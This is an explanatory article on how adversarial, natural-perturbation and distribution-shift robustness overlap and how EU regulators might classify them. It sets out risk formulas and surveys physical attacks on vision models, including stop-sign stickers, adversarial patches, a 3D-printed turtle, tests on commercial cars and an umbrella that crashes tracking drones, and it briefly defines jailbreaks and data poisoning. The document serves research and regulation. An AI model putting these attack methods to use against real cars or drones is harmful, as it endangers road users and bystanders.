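# Where adversarial, natural and distribution-shift robustness overlap, and how regulators should classify the cases

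## The three kinds of robustness

Robustness, in machine learning, is a system's ability to keep working well when its inputs or surroundings change. A camera system that reads road signs correctly on a clear day may misread them after someone has tampered with a sign, in fog, or in a foreign country. Researchers and standards bodies have a name for each situation. *Adversarial robustness* concerns attacks, *natural-perturbation robustness* concerns disturbances such as bad weather, and *distribution-shift robustness* concerns data that differ from the data the system learned from.

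The labels matter because legal duties depend on them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act covers accidental errors under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. A manufacturer, or an authority checking its work, needs to know which category a failure belongs to. Quite a few failures belong to more than one because of how the categories are defined.

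### Models, training data and perturbations

A trained model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. To build one that reads road signs, engineers collect photographs and label each with the right answer ("stop", "speed limit 50"). A training program compares the model's answers with the labels and changes the numbers a little at a time to reduce the error. Once the error is small enough, the engineers usually stop changing the numbers, and the model then has to handle photographs that were not in the collection.

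Those training photographs were taken on particular roads, in particular seasons, with particular cameras. The *training distribution* is what appears in them and how often, such as how many stop signs, how many night scenes and how much snow. Gojić, Vincan and colleagues (2023), in *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision*, call this the source distribution and contrast it with the target distribution, the pattern in the data the model meets later. Sometimes the two differ for an obvious reason, as when engineers train a model on sharp images and test it on blurry ones. In other cases the cause is hard to identify. Gojić and colleagues cite researchers who gathered new test images for two well-known collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the guidelines for building such collections. A broad range of models did significantly worse on the new images than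 on the old ones.

A *perturbation* is any change to an input under which someone tests a system, such as altered pixels, a swapped word or a new camera angle. Calling a system robust without naming the perturbation means very little. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, distinguish "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". The "of what" is the aspect of performance that should stay stable. For a sign-reading camera, this might be the share of all signs read correctly or the share of stop signs missed, which matters much more at a junction. The "to what" is the set of perturbations that the system must withstand.

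Testers commonly turn both answers into a comparison. They measure accuracy on ordinary and perturbed test data and treat a small gap as a sign of robustness, a practice Nolte and colleagues describe. Suppose a camera reads 98 signs in 100 correctly in clear weather and 90 in fog. Its accuracy drops by eight percentage points in fog, but this comparison doesn't show how well it reads signs with stickers on them.

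### One camera, three failures

A car might read road signs using a camera and a model trained on photographs from a single country, nearly all taken in good weather.

Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep behaving correctly when someone chooses the input to cause an error. For example, an attacker might work out where to put strips of tape on a stop sign so that a model reads it as a speed limit, while a passing driver still sees a stop sign with some tape on it. Much of the research concerns changes to image files that no human would notice. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey that summarises 380 papers, defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, non-random modifications that maximise a model's error. The tape is plainly an attack, but it does not fit this definition well because it is visible.

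Natural-perturbation robustness is the ability to keep behaving correctly under disturbances that nobody chose, such as fog, blur or sensor noise in low light. Tesla's driving systems have had both adversarial and natural failures. Tocchetti and colleagues mention stickers on the ground that fooled Autopilot, as well as a natural case in which Full Self-Driving mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

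Distribution-shift robustness is the ability to maintain performance when the data in use follow a different distribution from the training data. The car needs it after crossing a border, where the images are clear but the signs' shapes, colours and wording differ from anything in the training photographs. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital upgrading its X-ray machine, where the new machine may format or present its images differently.

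A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) on testing neural networks (the layered models behind most image and language systems) contains a close parallel to the foreign signs. It describes a speech recogniser that is designed for German as spoken in Germany but used by Austrians. Austrian German is *out-of-domain*, meaning outside the range of inputs and conditions that the system is intended to handle. Testing the recogniser on Austrian German tells users what to expect in Austria, although the system is still not intended for use there. The draft also considers a system meant for equal numbers of male and female speakers that ends up serving a group in which 80% are men. Its overall performance can change because the proportions have changed, even if every voice is of a kind it was designed to handle.

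### Why the definitions overlap

The three kinds of robustness are defined by different criteria, though the examples of tape, fog and foreign signs perhaps make them look like categories in a single scheme. A change is adversarial because of who caused it and for what purpose, and natural because of its origin or else its kind. Distribution shift is a statistical relation between two sets of data, whatever its cause. An investigator would settle whether a change was adversarial by finding out what some person intended, but would have to compare two collections of photographs to identify a distribution shift, because a single photograph cannot show one.

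Because the criteria concern different things, one event can meet all three. Suppose an insurance fraudster wants a driverless taxi to run a particular stop sign. From experimenting with the same model at home, the fraudster knows that it fails in dense fog when the camera looks up at the sign from below. Without touching the sign, the fraudster waits for a foggy morning and orders a taxi to a junction at the bottom of a hill. The case is adversarial because someone chose the input to cause an error, natural because the disturbance is fog, and a distribution shift because the training photographs contained almost no fog.

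Fog still counts as natural when the fraudster picks it, because the label describes the kind of disturbance. Defining a natural disturbance as one that nobody chose would keep the adversarial and natural classes apart, but two identical pictures of the same sign in the same fog could then fall into different classes because of someone's intentions, which the pictures don't show. Researchers don't hold to that definition in practice either. Gojić and colleagues discuss natural robustness partly through ImageNet-C, a synthetic test collection whose makers used software to degrade ordinary photographs, including by adding fog.

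With "natural" read as a matter of kind, five events compare as follows.

| Event | Did someone choose it to cause an error? | Is the disturbance of a natural kind? | Do the data in use differ from the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape placed to deceive the camera | Yes | No | Yes, if the training photographs had no such signs |
| Fog, rare in the training photographs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fog, as common in training as on the road | No | Yes | No |
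| Clean foreign signs in clear air | No | No | Yes |
| Fog that a fraudster waited for | Yes | Yes | Yes, if fog was rare in training |

### Two classes or three

Surveys disagree on how many kinds of robustness there are. Tocchetti and colleagues find two main branches, adversarial and natural. They don't give distribution shift a separate branch because natural perturbations make the test data differ from the training data, and they say "distribution shift" is one of several overlapping terms the literature uses for that difference. Gojić and colleagues merge natural and distribution-shift robustness, defining natural robustness as maintaining performance under distribution shifts caused by natural variation. In their example, a model trained on road signs where it seldom snows may give unpredictable answers when the same sign appears in heavy snow.

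Other authors draw the boundaries less clearly. Nolte and colleagues place distribution shift at the centre of non-adversarial robustness and add research on noisy data as a further strand. Tamponi and colleagues treat natural robustness and distribution shift as two names for one thing, but earlier in the same paper they list generalisation across domains and resistance to natural image corruption as separate meanings of "robustness" in computer vision.

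Natural disturbances and distribution shifts overlap, as the two-class view recognizes, but neither class contains the other. Fog or snow that was missing from the training data belongs to both, while the table also has a row for fog without a shift and a row for a shift without any disturbance. The experimental evidence on whether robustness to one brings robustness to the other is mixed. Gojić and colleagues report one study in which robustness to software-made changes did not carry over to real-world shifts unless the model had trained on large and varied data, and a later one that achieved comparable robustness on both. A manufacturer who has tested a camera only in simulated fog should not assume much about how it will perform abroad, and a regulator who accepts one term for both kinds of robustness may never ask. That is a decent reason to keep three names, even if some events fit two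 of them.

### Standards and the law

A technical standard sets out specifications for a product, process or service, which may include terms, performance levels or test methods. Companies follow it voluntarily. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that, once cited in the EU's Official Journal, gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance with the law. A company may choose not to follow it, but must then show by other means that it meets the legal requirement, so in practice the wording of a harmonised standard can determine what companies test.

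Three texts come up repeatedly in arguments about classification. ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, covers mathematical proof in ISO (2023) and statistical testing in a 2025 draft. The European draft prEN 18282, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out cybersecurity measures for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, including measures against altered training data and deceptive inputs. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include some medical devices and systems for university admissions, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

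The overlap extends to formal definitions. A CEN-CENELEC document on cybersecurity defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that results in significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so an image of a stop sign in light mist would qualify if the mist caused a model to read it as a speed limit sign.

Much of this wording could still change. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment in May 2026, and *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a separate European standard for robustness. The quality management standard for high-risk AI is further along. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the European Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026.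 The AI Act itself applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

### Five borderline cases and two ways of sorting them

The taxi fraudster is an invention, but researchers have studied at least five kinds of failure that strain the classes in a similar way.

- An *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern that an attacker places in a scene, where it has to go on fooling the camera through ordinary changes of distance, angle and light.
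- In a *worst-case search over natural changes*, testers borrow an attacker's methods to find the most damaging rotation, blur or fog, although no attacker need exist.
- A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general, as when a model learns to recognise stop signs partly by the hedges behind them; a new place can break the link, and an attacker can exploit it.
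- *Data poisoning* is the alteration of training data in order to change how the trained model behaves, so the attack itself creates a difference between the training data and the world.
- A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a language model to do what its safety training should make it refuse, and it may be nothing stranger than a request in a style that the safety training barely covered.

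Regulators could sort these cases by type of perturbation, such as a change to the pixels, weather, wording or training data. Or they could sort by *threat model*, which states an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and point of access, with "no attacker" as one possible entry. The two schemes treat the taxi differently. Under the first, the fraudster's fog is treated like any other fog, and the manufacturer tests for them together. Under the second, it matters that the fraudster could experiment on a copy of the model at home and choose the junction, because a test that averages over ordinary foggy mornings could miss the danger.

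## The mathematics the three kinds share

The taxi company could test its cameras by averaging over many foggy mornings or by searching for the worst one. The formulas for the two tests are nearly identical, except that one has an average where the other has a maximum. The formulas for distribution shift are similar, and in one important case a formula about attacks and a formula about shifts always give the same number.

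### Ordinary risk

All the formulas start from a *loss*, a number for how bad a single answer is. In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0. Let x be an input such as a photograph, y the right answer and h the model. Then h(x) is the model's answer, and ℓ(h(x), y) is its loss on that photograph. *Risk* is the average loss:

> ordinary risk = E ℓ(h(x), y), with (x, y) ∼ P

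E means the expected value, an average that gives more weight to more likely cases. The last part means that the photograph and its answer come from P, which for now is the training distribution. If the loss is always 1 or 0, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can collect every photograph that P could produce, so testers estimate the risk from a sample.

Suppose testers have 100 stop signs and can show each one at 100 brightness settings. At the normal setting, the model reads every sign correctly, so its ordinary risk is zero. It also reads 90 of the signs correctly at every other setting. It fails on each of the remaining ten at exactly one setting, which is different for each sign.

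### Random and worst-case perturbations

Let δ be a perturbation and Δ the perturbation set. If chance picks the perturbation, the risk is an average over the set:

> random-perturbation risk = E ℓ(h(x + δ), y), with (x, y) ∼ P and δ ∼ μ

Here μ gives the probability of each perturbation in Δ. In the example, one sign in ten is vulnerable, and a random setting exposes the vulnerability one time in a hundred, so the risk is 0.1%.

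For an attack, the average over the set becomes a maximum:

> adversarial risk = E ( max over δ in Δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ), with (x, y) ∼ P

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can pick a different perturbation for each photograph. All ten vulnerable signs now count as failures, so the risk is 10%, a hundred times higher for the same model, signs and settings. An attacker who had to pick one setting for all 100 signs would cause at most one error.

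Both formulas compare the model's answer with the original y, so they assume that the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged. A few strips of tape on a stop sign don't change the right answer, but tape that turns a 3 into an 8 on a speed limit sign does. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) contrasts this definition of adversarial risk with one that uses the correct answer for the perturbed input. A perfect model has no adversarial risk under the alternative, but even the best possible model may have some under the usual definition.

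Most research on attacks uses a Δ that contains every change up to a certain size, such as 8 steps per pixel on a 256-level brightness scale. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, point out that such a set cannot represent snow or a change of lighting. They replace x + δ with G(x, δ), a function that takes a clear photograph x and a setting δ and returns, say, a snowy version of the same scene. The rest of the formula is unchanged, so testers can take the same maximum over amounts of snow, rotations or camera angles.

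### Risk under a shift

Distribution shift needs even less new notation. The data in use come from another distribution, Q:

> shifted risk = E ℓ(h(x), y), with (x, y) ∼ Q

The distribution Q might describe signs in a foreign country, or the training photographs after random changes to their brightness. Random-perturbation risk is therefore a special case of shifted risk.

Manufacturers seldom know Q in advance. One cautious response is to consider every distribution within some distance of P and take the worst:

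> distributionally robust risk = max over Q in N(P) of E ℓ(h(x), y), with (x, y) ∼ Q

N(P) is the neighbourhood of P, the set of distributions close enough to P to be worth considering. The maximum is now outside the average, so it is taken over whole distributions, which seems quite different from altering photographs one by one.

### Why a bounded attack is also a worst-case shift

Whether the two really differ depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. Suppose we pair each photograph in a pile from the training roads with one in a pile of altered photographs that has the same right answer, keeping the pairs as close together as possible. The *Wasserstein distance* of order 1 is the average distance within the pairs, and the *Wasserstein-infinity distance* is the largest. A Wasserstein-infinity ball of radius ε around P therefore contains every distribution that someone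 could make from P by moving each photograph no further than ε.

If N(P) is that ball and Δ contains all perturbations of size ε or less, then adversarial risk and distributionally robust risk are equal.

If an attacker finds the most damaging perturbation in Δ for each photograph, the altered photographs form a new distribution, Q₁. No photograph has moved further than ε, so Q₁ lies in the ball, and the average loss under Q₁ is exactly the adversarial risk. Distributionally robust risk is the average loss under the worst distribution in the ball, so it is at least as high as adversarial risk.

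Now take any distribution Q in the ball, whatever caused it. Each photograph from Q has a partner from P within ε of it, and an attacker who started from the partner could have produced it. The photograph's loss therefore cannot exceed the worst loss that attacker could cause. Averaged over all the pairs, this means the risk under Q cannot exceed the adversarial risk. Because this holds for every Q in the ball, distributionally robust risk is also no higher than adversarial risk, and the two must be equal.

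*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, states the result as a proposition. In *adversarial training*, the standard defence, the training program repeatedly searches for damaging perturbations and adjusts the model to withstand them. Because of the equality, this also trains the model against the worst distribution shift of a certain size.

The equality depends on the choice of distance. With order 1, only the average movement has to stay within ε, so a shift could move one photograph in a hundred by 100ε and leave the rest unchanged. More distributions qualify, and the worst of them is at least as bad as the attack, and in some problems infinitely bad. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes orders below 2 because, when a little probability moves very far, the squared error used in regression grows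 faster than the quantity those orders limit.

An attack test can still say something about shifts that are small only on average. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) gives this bound for error rates:

> error rate after the shift ≤ adversarial error rate at radius R + m/R

Here m is the average distance the shift moves inputs, and testers may choose any R. If the average movement is 0.05, at most a tenth of the inputs moved by 0.5 or more. Suppose attacks of size up to 0.5 cause errors on 8% of inputs. Even if the model fails on every input that moved further, its error rate after the shift is at most 18%.

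Many real shifts are not small in either sense. One example is the speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women but used by a group that is 80% men. To turn the first distribution into the second, three recordings in ten would have to change from a woman's voice to a man's. Each of those changes is large, so the new distribution lies outside any small Wasserstein-infinity ball, even though every recording in it is ordinary. Testing the recogniser against small attacks would reveal little about how it handles the new group.

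### Between the average and the worst case

An average can hide a rare failure, and a maximum can let one very unlikely perturbation decide the result. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put both on one scale. For a single photograph, they compute

> ( E ℓ(h(x + δ), y)^q )^(1/q), with δ ∼ μ

and then average the result over all photographs. When q is 1, this is the random-perturbation risk. Raising losses to a higher power gives the large ones more influence, and as q grows without limit the result approaches the maximum. For a stop sign that the model misreads at one brightness setting in 100, the formula gives 0.01 at q = 1, 0.1 at q = 2, 0.63 at q = 10 and about 0.95 at q = 100.

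Rice and colleagues compared differently trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, allowing pixel values to change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used a smoother loss that can exceed 1.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

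The ordinary model has the lower loss on average but the higher loss by q = 10, so which model is more robust depends on the choice of q. The loss is also hard to measure when q is high. At q = 1,000, plain random sampling gave an estimate of 1.216 for the ordinary model, whereas a method that concentrates its samples where losses are high gave an estimate of 4.991.

A value of q has no obvious practical meaning, which is one reason for measuring *probabilistic robustness* with a tolerance instead. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count a photograph as a failure only if the model gets more than a share ρ of its perturbed versions wrong:

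> risk at tolerance ρ = share of (x, y) ∼ P for which Pr( h(x + δ) ≠ y ) > ρ, with δ ∼ μ

Pr means probability. The ten vulnerable stop signs each fail at 1% of settings, so the risk is zero if the tolerance is 5%, but 10% if the tolerance is 0.5%. For other kinds of loss, Robey and colleagues use a percentile. At a tolerance of 1%, the risk for each photograph is the loss that only the worst 1% of perturbations exceed. Percentiles are awkward to train on, so the researchers' algorithm instead reduces the average loss within that worst 1%. Investors call this average conditional value at risk, and it is never below the percentile.

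On CIFAR-10, the resulting model correctly classified 93.82% of unaltered images, close to the 94.38% achieved with ordinary training. It also withstood at least 99% of random perturbations on 88.55% of images, compared with 82.90% for the best adversarially trained model. When Robey and colleagues attacked it deliberately, its accuracy fell to 0.71%. The perturbations that caused these errors belonged to the same set as the random ones, but were too rare to affect the random-perturbation result.

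*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirms the gap on a larger scale, comparing 229 models trained in 13 ways. The table below shows its results for one network design on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. The noise column covers only images that the model classified correctly before the changes.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
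| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

Adversarial training helped against both noise and attacks, but training with noise did not help against the strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods for random perturbations.

That suggestion depends partly on the denominator. *PRBench* excludes images that a model misclassified before any alteration, and reports that code from the 2022 study by Robey's group included them. At a tolerance of 1%, the adversarially trained model passes on 98.01% of the images it first classified correctly, and the ordinary model on 89.82%. Multiplying these figures by each model's accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of all images that it classifies both correctly and robustly, about 82% for the adversarially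 trained model and 85% for the ordinary one. A manufacturer could truthfully report either comparison, so a regulator who wants figures for probabilistic robustness would have to specify the denominator.

The distribution μ matters even more. Testers usually pick a convenient one, such as uniform noise, without much evidence that real disturbances follow it. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead search a family of noise distributions for the one that gives the model its lowest robustness score. They prove that this score is no higher than the score for any distribution in the family and no lower than the adversarial score. If the family includes every distribution, even those that put all their probability on a single perturbation, it equals the adversarial score.

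With changes of up to 16 brightness steps, one CIFAR-10 model scored 97.21% under uniform noise, 76.29% under the worst noise distribution the testers found and 0% under the strongest attack. The first two figures both describe random noise, and the 21-point difference between them comes entirely from the choice of μ. The testers searched only a limited family of distributions, so a worse one may exist.

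In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) connect the average and the worst case in training. They prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which training can raise. If a model makes an error only when its loss reaches some level γ, the probability of an error is at most the average loss divided by γ. With the usual loss for classifiers, a wrong answer always has a loss of at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.07 under noise means an error rate of at most about 10%. Raising the bound leads to a form of adversarial training that gives less weight to the most extreme examples. This consistently improved probabilistic robustness in their experiments.

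A single robustness score means little when so many measures are available. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) argues that existing measures often disagree fundamentally because each captures only part of robustness.

### From noise to attacks

A model can withstand nearly all random noise and still fail under every attack. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that noise usually has to be very strong to fool a network, while a tiny perturbation in the right direction almost always fools it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that geometry accounts for much of this difference.

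A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, so one can treat it as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Testers add *Gaussian noise* by changing each number by an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the model is wrong about everything beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the clean photograph. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the photograph across, and that part is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The error rate p is the chance that this number exceeds d:

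> p = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(t) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below t. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, which takes a probability and returns the corresponding t.

If σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and the error rate is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions, and 0.1 × √150,528 is about 39. The model classifies the photograph correctly after 99% of random pushes of about that length, yet a push of length 0.23 in the right direction is enough to cause an error. Spread evenly over the whole photograph, that smaller push would change each number by about a sixth of one brightness step. Ford and colleagues work through the same example for CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3,072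 numbers, and find that the nearest error is still more than 20 times closer than typical noise.

The formula also implies that a noise test of ordinary size can establish little about where the boundary is. A boundary at 0.5 would require an error rate of about one in 3.5 million, and a boundary at 0.4 would require about one in 32,000. A test on 10,000 noisy photographs would probably find no errors in either case.

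Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the predicted distances with the distances to errors they found by searching. The two were close for most test images from both CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection. In one ImageNet example, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong class, rather than one particular class, found another at 0.024, so the formula can be off by a factor of ten.

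A weaker result holds for a boundary of any shape. Take the region where the model makes errors and enlarge it by adding every point within a distance r. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, among regions with the same initial probability p, one with a flat edge gains the least probability. The enlarged region therefore has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), which reaches one half when r = −σ Φ⁻¹(p). For any error rate below 50%, at least half of all noisy photographs lie within that distance of an error. In the worked example, the median distance to an error is at most 0.23.

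This guarantee covers only noisy photographs. The clean photograph could be further from any error than its noisy versions are, for example if the errors lay in a ring around it. Ford and colleagues found one model for handwritten digits that had become more robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate on noisy images.

The connection also does not extend to every natural disturbance. Adversarial training improved average performance on a standard set of simulated disturbances, especially blur. But on the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model classified only 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model, and it also did worse in severe fog. A camera maker who trains a model to resist attacks could therefore easily make it worse in fog.

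### The three choices that separate the classes

The formulas differ in what selects the change, which set it comes from, and whether the average or the worst result counts.

| Measure | What selects the change | From which set | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-perturbation risk | Chance | Perturbations of each input | Average |
| Risk at tolerance ρ | Chance | Perturbations of each input | Whether more than a share ρ fail |
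| Adversarial risk | A search for each input | Perturbations of each input | Worst |
| Shifted risk | Circumstances, such as a new country | One new distribution | Average |
| Distributionally robust risk | A search over distributions | Distributions near P | Worst |

The mathematics does not tie these choices together, although people often associate attackers with tiny pixel changes and the worst case, and nature with weather and the average. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes a "lazy adversary" who draws a perturbation at random from a chosen set instead of searching for the worst one. This is an attack, but its formula involves the probability of failure under random perturbations. Safety engineers can also measure the worst case over a range of fog densities with no attacker in mind. A regulator may be able to infer from a label such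 as "adversarial" who selected the change, but the size of the measured risk also depends on the other two choices.

### What the formulas leave out

Intent does not appear anywhere. The fraudster's fog and ordinary fog of the same density are the same δ, with the same loss.

The mathematics also leaves out effort. Every perturbation inside Δ is treated as effortless and every perturbation outside it as impossible. The adversarial risk of the stop signs is 10% whether an attacker needs one attempt or a million to find the bad brightness setting. In practice, an attacker who knows that a sign is vulnerable but has to guess the setting succeeds on average once in a hundred tries, and needs 69 independent guesses for an even chance. An attacker with a copy of the model can test every setting beforehand and succeed on the first real attempt. Knowledge can therefore raise the same attacker's chance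 of success per attempt from roughly the average over all settings to the maximum.

The formulas also hold the model and the perturbation set fixed, while attackers adapt. Ford and colleagues re-examined several published defences that had seemed to work because they disrupted the slopes that a standard search follows. The true maximum had not fallen, and other researchers soon found the errors with other search methods. None of these defences had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised suspicion earlier. Attackers can also use changes outside the perturbation set. If the taxi company fixes the fog problem, the fraudster can look for another weakness, possibly outside the Δ that the company tested.

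## Adversarial patches and other physical objects

A perturbation computed for one digital image usually stops working when someone prints it and photographs the print, because the camera angle and light change and the printer gets the colours slightly wrong. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attack can survive these changes if it accounts for them when computing the perturbation. Before then, the failure of printed perturbations had suggested that attacks on image models posed little danger to cameras on real roads.

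### Averaging over viewpoints

An ordinary attack looks for an altered image x′, close to the original x, to which the model gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer. The method of Athalye and colleagues, *expectation over transformation*, looks for an x′ that does this on average over many ways of seeing it:

> choose x′ to maximise E [ log P(wrong answer | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t ∼ T

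P is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. Each t is one transformation, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, and T gives the probability of each. The number λ sets how heavily visible changes count against the pattern. The search resembles training, except that the program adjusts the pattern while the model stays fixed.

For 3D-printed objects, T covered every rotation, a range of camera distances, light from half to double the normal level, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. A manufacturer could use much the same list to test a camera's natural-perturbation robustness. The researchers printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a model classify it as a rifle, and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The model classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as something else incorrect in 16 and as a turtle in two. A baseball designed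 to be classified as an espresso was classified as one in 59 of 100 photographs.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. Their patch replaces part of the picture, and they designed it to work on average across different backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations. A model classified a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed patch beside the banana, the model classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. The patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster. It was less effective on a commercial app that the researchers had not used in designing it, where it had to fill a large part of the image to work.

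The formula for a patch differs from the one for adversarial risk in where the maximum goes. Someone who sticks a patch on a sign chooses once, and the same patch has to work on every car that passes, so the maximum moves outside the average:

> patch risk = max over p in Δ of E ℓ(h(A(p, x, t)), y), with (x, y) ∼ P and t ∼ T

A(p, x, t) is photograph x with patch p added under transformation t. For the 100 stop signs and 100 brightness settings, choosing one setting for all the signs gives a risk of 1%, compared with 0.1% for random settings and 10% for choosing a setting separately for each sign. A patch attack mixes two kinds of test, because the patch is found by a search but the view is random.

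The attack's success also depends on how well it models natural conditions. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a more recent patch study, averages over rotations of up to 20 degrees, sizes from 25% to 125% of the original, and modest changes in brightness and contrast. Neither that list nor the one for the turtle includes rain or fog, so a patch that works on a clear day might fail in heavy rain.

### Stickers on a stop sign

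Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. To design the stickers, they used photographs taken at different distances and angles as well as simulated changes, because simulation can miss subtle physical effects. A model trained on American signs classified the stickered sign as a 45 mph speed limit in photographs from all 15 positions tested, which were 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They also filmed the sign while driving towards it at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The model misclassified the sign in the same way in 84.8% of the frames checked, whereas it had classified the sign without stickers correctly in every frame.

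Another set of stickers, made to look like graffiti spelling "LOVE" and "HATE", worked from 10 of the 15 positions. Eykholt and colleagues print a photograph of real graffiti on a stop sign next to their own version. A passer-by would seem to have little reason to report one and not the other.

The researchers cropped each picture by hand, so these models only had to classify a sign that somebody had already found. With looser, partly random cropping, the rate of "speed limit 45" labels fell to 70%. A car needs a *detector*, which finds objects in a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* then reported posters and stickers that made detectors miss or mislabel a stop sign.

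### Commercial cars

Results on research models may not hold for commercial products, though. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system, which left open how common the weakness was. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They tried three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, all meant to keep a car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using public models and hoped they would also work on the cars.

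The researchers tested three attacks, using two public models for each, on five pairings of a car with a sign it could read. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times, at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. The stickers worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks moved from one model to another.

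The 6.67% figure is an average and doesn't measure the danger to any particular car. Both successes were against the same car's reading of stop signs. An attacker who knew that would use one of those two stickers on that car and ignore the other 28 combinations, so its owners' risk is much closer to the maximum than to the average. Three runs are also weak evidence about any single combination, since a sticker that works 60% of the time will fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. The 84 failures together are much better evidence that these attacks don't carry over to most cars.

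Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove on. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there until they had passed the spot. A sticker that hides a sign must therefore work whenever the car might detect the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once.

Suppose a car gets ten independent chances to read a sign and remembers any sign it detects. A hiding sticker that works 90% of the time on each chance then succeeds overall only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a fake sign that works 10% of the time on each chance succeeds 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less. By contrast, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against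 Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its fake signs fooled two commercial systems 97% of the time, over ten drives in each scenario.

Memory presumably helps in ordinary driving too, because a car needs to retain the speed limit when a lorry blocks its view of the sign. But memory would also preserve a mistake caused by a glimpse of a poster. One design choice can improve robustness to some attacks and natural disturbances while reducing robustness to others.

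### Drones and robots

A drone that follows a person draws a box around them in the camera image and tries to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) designed an umbrella whose pattern makes the box shrink. The drone reacts as if the person were walking away and flies closer, until it crashes or someone can catch it with a net. The umbrella always worked on a drone whose tracking model they knew. They also captured or crashed commercial drones in tests on the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1.

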